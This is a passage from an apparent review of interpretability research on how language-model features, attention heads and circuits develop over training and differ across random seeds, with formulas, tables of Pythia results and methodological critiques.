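Split features are another possible reason. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, Ge and colleagues found three features that all fire on long stretches of repeated text and contribute to induction. Each existed for only part of training, and their periods did not overlap. At every checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one feature for repeated text was active. Larger dictionaries split the same concept into more features. Someone who looked only at the last of these features would conclude that the concept formed late, although a version of it had existed since about step 2,000.

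That example comes from a different model and dictionary, so it can't fully explain the late features in Pythia-6.9B. The results suggest that models keep refining features for repeated text long after induction heads form, but they don't imply that the heads form late. Ge and colleagues see the order of the features as consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads, but the long gap between the two kinds of feature is weak evidence of how far apart the heads form.

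### Linking features to behaviour and to the loss

To find which features matter for a task, Ge and colleagues scored features much as EAP-IG scores edges, using ten blends of the original and corrupted prompts.

On sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first. Features that mark the phrase "near the desk", or its end, came later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training. This resembles the turnover that Yao and colleagues found among agreement heads. Two of the three detect the end of the phrase, one more accurately than the other, so part of the turnover could come from the crosscoder splitting a single feature.

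On subject-verb agreement, removing a few dozen top features ruined performance, and keeping only those features restored it. Random sets of features had far less effect. On IOI, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it, possibly because the task needs more than the features that distinguish the two names.

Ge and colleagues also asked what a model learns before step 1,000, when loss falls quickly but few new features have formed. They compared its predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in ordinary text. The predictions soon came close to both, and the loss approached the lowest value that a model using only those frequencies could reach. They conclude that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase.

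Their second piece of evidence concerns how features share space. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Ge and colleagues give each feature a score of

‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

where uᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and two features with identical directions score ½ each. The total fell early in training, then rose around the turning point to about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M.

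The frequency comparison is stronger evidence than the dimension score, because only the dimension score depends on a crosscoder. Crosscoders find only sparse features, so if early models represent information densely, as Ge and colleagues suggest, a crosscoder will miss much of it.

### Measuring what a feature contributes

A feature can have a large norm without affecting the task under study, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compare features by their effects instead of their norms. They train each crosscoder on only two or three checkpoints, which takes 6 to 12 hours on one A100 GPU for models of about a billion parameters.

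They chose checkpoints where accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the similarity of middle-layer activations changed markedly:

| Model | Tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B (multilingual) | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The Pythia figures seem to be based on 2 million tokens per step, which would put the checkpoints at steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Accuracy rose from near 50% to above 90% between the first and third checkpoints.

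The indirect effect of a feature is the change in the log-probability gap between the wrong and right verbs when its activation is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimate it from slopes, then divide its absolute value at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints:

relative indirect effect at c = |IE(c)| / ( |IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)| )

Feature 3852 in Pythia-1B fires on "man", usually as a noun but sometimes in words like "manned". The share of its total effect on agreement is 0.52 at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion.

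The model may have represented "man" throughout but not used it for agreement at 4 billion tokens, or it may have relied on another feature or layer at that point. The feature's shares therefore don't establish that the model dropped it and later recovered it. Because the formula uses absolute values, the feature could have helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another. The shares also don't measure the size of the effects, since a feature with effects ten times as large would have the same three shares.

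To test the relative indirect effect, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time. The measure correlated at about 0.95 with how the damage was divided between two checkpoints. A similar ratio of decoder norms correlated at 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo. The first correlation is expected to be high because the relative indirect effect estimates the same damage. The other two are more informative because they show that norms are a reasonable but imperfect guide to which features matter for a task.

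Early features in Pythia and OLMo often detected particular word endings or irregular nouns, while later ones detected broader classes such as plural nouns for people. New features kept becoming important after accuracy levelled off. In BLOOM, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their top agreement features by the end, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

These findings cover only what the crosscoder captures. In the three-checkpoint Pythia crosscoder, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens but by 0.54 at the last checkpoint, so the crosscoder misses a good deal of what the final model uses. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds and averaged these reconstruction results, but the averages don't show whether another crosscoder seed would produce a counterpart to feature 3852 with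 the same history.

### Features in the output weights

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied the method to weights instead of activations. A model's unembedding matrix has one row per token, and the token's logit is the product of its row w with the final activation vector h. Between two checkpoints, the logit changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

A model can get better at a task because its activations improve, its unembedding improves, or both. He and colleagues trained crosscoders on the rows of the unembedding at 32 checkpoints, which requires no text.

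In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the unembedding reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. A similar peak in OLMo-2-7B was not statistically distinguishable from chance. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear classifier trained on the final activations could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

Tigges and colleagues computed some head scores through the unembedding, as He and colleagues point out. An early rise in a name-mover score might therefore come partly from the unembedding and not only from the head, which affects how researchers date the circuit's formation. Induction scores based on attention avoid this problem.

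He and colleagues tested whether the unembedding's learning speed matters by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the step at which the median feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, while final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other. They ran each setting only once.

They also tested how much the results depend on the dictionary. Twenty of 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same window of reorganisation. The proportions of features that fade, persist or emerge late barely changed with the dictionary's seed but changed greatly with its settings. In Pythia-1B, tripling the dictionary's size raised the share of persistent features from 22% to 64%, and leaving out checkpoints before step 256 cut the share of early-fading features from 24% to 0.02%. Getting almost the same proportions from several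 crosscoder seeds therefore doesn't show that the proportions are independent of the crosscoder's settings.

### Neurons across model seeds

Neurons can be compared across models without a dictionary, since each has a fixed place in its model and an activation that can be recorded. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared them this way in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), before crosscoders existed, using Stanford's models with five seeds at each of two sizes. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, averaged the result over the four other models, and called a neuron universal if the average exceeded 0.5.

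Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small, 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M passed the cutoff for universality, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as indicating that the previous token was a comma or that the text was medical.

Models with different seeds could still share most of their features despite these low percentages. If two models represented the same property along directions made of different mixtures of neurons, this test would find no match. The residual stream as a whole may be more stable across seeds than its individual neurons.

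## Comparing circuits and outputs between runs with different seeds

How much the seed matters depends on whether we compare benchmark scores, answers to individual questions, or the attention heads that produce those answers. Two runs can have the same score but get different questions right, and they can give the same answer using different attention heads.

### Answers and predictions

Average accuracy varies little between seeds. On eight benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia runs of the same size had similar learning curves, except for seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Loss spiked during training in those two runs, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Anyone comparing circuits across the ten 410M runs should check whether the results depend on these two seeds.

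Individual answers agree less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. If both runs spread their answers evenly over four options, c is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Agreement with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

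At the early peak, the models had only just begun to beat random guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they all chose the same wrong answers by default, so the peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. From step 10,000 onwards, each run's answers moved closer to its own final ones, but agreement between runs did not rise, so the runs seem to settle on partly different answers. At the two smallest sizes, the original run may also have been trained on different data.

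Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that runs assign to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two runs give to token s. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows when one run expects tokens that the other considers unlikely. They averaged it over pairs of runs, using five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and 4,662 tokens of text held out from training. The difference between seeds went through four phases:

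| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Overall token frequencies, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Tokens that increasingly depend on context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, levels off in the smallest | Tokens that depend on context |

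Between steps 256 and 2,000, every run improves while the runs grow less alike. This is possible because at step 256 they all make the same mistake of ignoring context. Suppose two runs both give the correct word a probability of 1% in each of two sentences. Later, one run gives it 50% in the first sentence and still 1% in the second, while the other run does the reverse. Each run's average loss has fallen from 4.6 to 2.6 nats, but the runs now disagree about both sentences. They would have to become alike again only if both came close to the true probabilities. Larger models can get closer, which may be why their runs reconverge. Runs of the smallest models finish training about as different from each other as they were at the start.

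Fehlauer and colleagues note that reconvergence begins around the time induction heads form, and suggest that these heads might stabilise training. But the learning rate also stops rising at about step 2,000, and the neighbouring checkpoints in their analysis are at steps 1,000 and 4,000, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two is responsible.

Kappa peaks at step 1,000, when the KL divergence is already rising. This is possible because kappa depends only on which option a model ranks highest, and two runs can choose the same option with increasingly different probabilities. Correlations can mislead too. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained models have almost uncorrelated losses on individual tokens, even though both make nearly uniform predictions.

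Nanda's guess that runs with different seeds would agree on easy text and differ on hard text is partly right. By the end of training, runs agreed closely on very predictable tokens, but among tokens with a loss above about 1 bit, agreement depended little on difficulty. Runs also agreed more on common words and function words such as "the" than on nouns and verbs. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began.

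Van der Wal and colleagues also trained classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The classifiers improved on a similar schedule across seeds. Because each model had its own classifier, this shows that runs hold similar amounts of information, but not that they represent it in the same way.

### Attention patterns

Attention patterns are easier to compare across runs than activations. Each entry in a head's attention matrix is the weight that one token gives to another, so it has the same meaning in every model. But heads within a layer have no natural order, so head 6 in one run need not resemble head 6 in another.

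Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore look for each head's closest counterpart. Their score for a head h in run m takes four steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompt, flatten the attention matrices of head h and a head j in another run into lists of numbers, and calculate their cosine similarity.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
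3. Repeat for every head j in the same layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

As a formula, with N runs and a set P of prompts, this is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σₙ maxⱼ [ 1/|P| × Σₚ cos( Aₕᵐ(p), Aⱼⁿ(p) ) ]

where Aₕᵐ(p) is the attention matrix of head h in run m on prompt p, and n runs over all the runs except m.

The study covered 26 configurations of GPT-style models. Twenty-four of these combined two, four or eight layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, and with one of two optimisers. Each of the 24 was trained 50 times. The other two configurations were the size of GPT-2 small, one for each optimiser, and each was trained five times.

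In nearly every configuration with at least eight layers, the layers around the middle of the network matched worst. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip was deeper in models with more layers.

Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay, raised the scores in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only ones, while barely changing the quality of their predictions. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to have lower scores. The correlation between query weight size and score was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but eight of them have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

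Taking the best match makes the scores harder to interpret. The maximum over many candidates tends to be higher than the maximum over few, even if none is a true counterpart. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, the scores rose slightly for this reason. Several heads can also share one match. If one run has three previous-token heads and another has only one, all three can score highly, so the score is a poor measure of how many heads do a job.

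Bali and colleagues do not report a chance baseline, such as the score for untrained heads. A baseline matters here because heads can look alike without having learned the same function. Untrained heads spread their attention fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so two of them could score well above zero. Two trained heads that mostly attend to the first token would also match, even if they otherwise behave differently. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for chance in their neuron comparison.

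Another of their results suggests that the missing baseline affects the comparison between layers. Within a single model, heads in early and late layers resembled their neighbours more than heads in middle layers did. If all the heads in a layer are similar, almost any head in the other run will be a good match. Some of the dip in the middle layers may therefore occur because the heads there are more varied.

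Prompt length also affects the similarity score. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the matrix is the same for every head. Suppose two heads put all their attention on a single token in every row, and never on the same one after the first row. Their similarity would still be 0.2 on a 5-token prompt, but only 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that scores fall sharply as prompts get longer. They suggest that longer prompts give heads more ways to differ, but the fixed first row probably also contributes.

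The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compares these similarities between runs. Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, so two runs can score 1 even if the same feature points in different directions. The heads were scored with a different measure, so we can't use the gap between the two scores to judge how much more stable the residual stream is.

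A head's counterpart in another run may also be in a different layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studies heads in Pythia-14M that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, for example from "lamb" to "marinated". In all nine seeds, attention to that word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the others.

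*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) maps how changes to each head's weights affect the loss on different kinds of token in a small two-layer model. The maps for four seeds had very similar overall shapes, although two of the trained models had two induction heads and the other two had one.

### Heads that carry the answer

Attention patterns show which tokens each head attends to, but not which heads the model's answer depends on. *The price of knowing how a network computes* tests this dependence with activation patching. The researchers run the model on one prompt but replace the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with those from a twin prompt that has a different answer. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the twin's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

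A set of heads is sufficient if the swap succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs, unless another threshold is stated. The study defines the circuit's size as the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

GPT-2 small needs three heads, while each of Stanford's five models of the same size needs two. The researchers tested each head individually and all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model. Each Stanford model had exactly one sufficient pair, but GPT-2 small had none, and its best pair succeeded 47% of the time. This difference isn't evidence of a seed effect, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models scale attention differently. Among the Stanford models, changing the seed didn't change the circuit size.

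The ten Pythia-160m runs vary more. The researchers tested them on 1,000 prompt pairs at the end of training:

| Run | IOI accuracy | Smallest set found for IOI | Success rate of best single head | Smallest set found for subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 5 | 28.9% | 4 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 2 | 86.5% | 3 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 1 | 99.4% | 2 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 3 | 75.4% | 3 |
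| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 3 | 27.7% | 4 |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 3 | 23.6% | 2 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 2 | 61.4% | 2 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 2 | 67.3% | 4 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 1 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 2 | 88.9% | 2 |

Accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how many heads a model needs to produce the answer. Seeds 5 and 8 are about equally accurate on IOI, but seed 5 needs three heads and seed 8 needs only one. Which seed needs more heads also depends on the task, since seed 8 needs more than seed 5 for subject-verb agreement.

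For IOI, the sizes of one, two and three are exact for these prompts, because the researchers ruled out every smaller set of heads. They also ruled out all pairs in the original run, but their search may have missed a set of three or four heads that is enough.

Two of the results are less clear-cut than they look in the table. In seed 9, the best single head falls just short of 90%, so another thousand prompts could change the size of the sufficient set from two to one. In seed 3, the model is right only 90.6% of the time, and swapping every head would succeed about as often, so any sufficient set has to do almost as well as the whole model. Setting the threshold relative to each model's accuracy would make the comparison fairer.

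### How thresholds and small samples mislead

Circuit size can jump even when the heads have barely changed. In one Stanford model, the best pair of heads had success rates of 95.8, 93.7, 94.4, 94.0 and 96.3% at five checkpoints late in training. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit size goes from two to three and back to two, but with a threshold of 90% it stays at two.

In the original Pythia-160m run, accuracy on IOI stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same 19 checkpoints, the size of the smallest set of heads found changed twelve times, ranging from one to five. Some of these changes reversed earlier ones and may have resulted from small movements across the threshold. But the best single head's success rate also fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, so the answer did come to depend on more heads.

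Across all ten runs and four tasks, the researchers compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. The circuit size changed in 66 pairs, but the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21, so at least 45 of the size changes happened while that head stayed the same. The study also plots the best success rate for each number of heads, which makes it easier to tell a large shift from a small one.

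Testing on too few prompts can also cause errors. Suppose a set of heads succeeds on 89% of all possible prompt pairs, just short of the threshold. On a random sample of 100 pairs, it would still score above 90% about a third of the time. Testing several sets and keeping the best makes a false result more likely, because the highest score may be due to chance.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 855 claims that one head fewer would be enough, all false for the sets they had found. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these claims 12% of the time. For claims that missed the threshold by at most two percentage points, the error rate was 38% with 100 prompts and still 15% with 2,000. The search that proposed the sets used 256 prompt pairs, and its estimates supported 151 of the 855 claims. A circuit found on one set of prompts should therefore be tested on another.

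The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance takes about four times as many. The researchers propose a test that keeps drawing prompts until the evidence is strong enough. The test has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a false claim, and in simulations it accepted false claims 0.1% of the time.

### The same algorithm with different numbers of heads

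These results are compatible with Tigges and colleagues' finding that the IOI algorithm stays broadly the same during training, because their ratios add up the effects of all the heads with the same role. If one head does most of a step at first and five heads later share it, the ratio for that step can stay level while the smallest sufficient set grows.

In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set consists of three of the four S-inhibition heads in the published circuit, and no name-movers. This result suggests that the swapping test detects the S-inhibition step. Swapping the outputs of those three heads can also redirect the name-movers. The set sizes might differ between Pythia runs because one run has a single strong S-inhibition head where another has several weaker ones. The runs could then still use the same algorithm, but the study doesn't identify the roles of the heads in the Pythia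 runs.

The test also leaves out part of the circuit, because it changes head outputs only at the last token, whereas the duplicate-token and induction heads act earlier, where the name is repeated. Two runs could detect the repetition in different ways and still have the same circuit size. Tigges and colleagues examined that earlier step, but in only one run at each model size. Neither study answers Nanda's Problem 5.34, whether models that differ only in seed implement IOI in the same way. Calculating the three path-patching ratios for all ten Pythia-160m runs would test this more directly.
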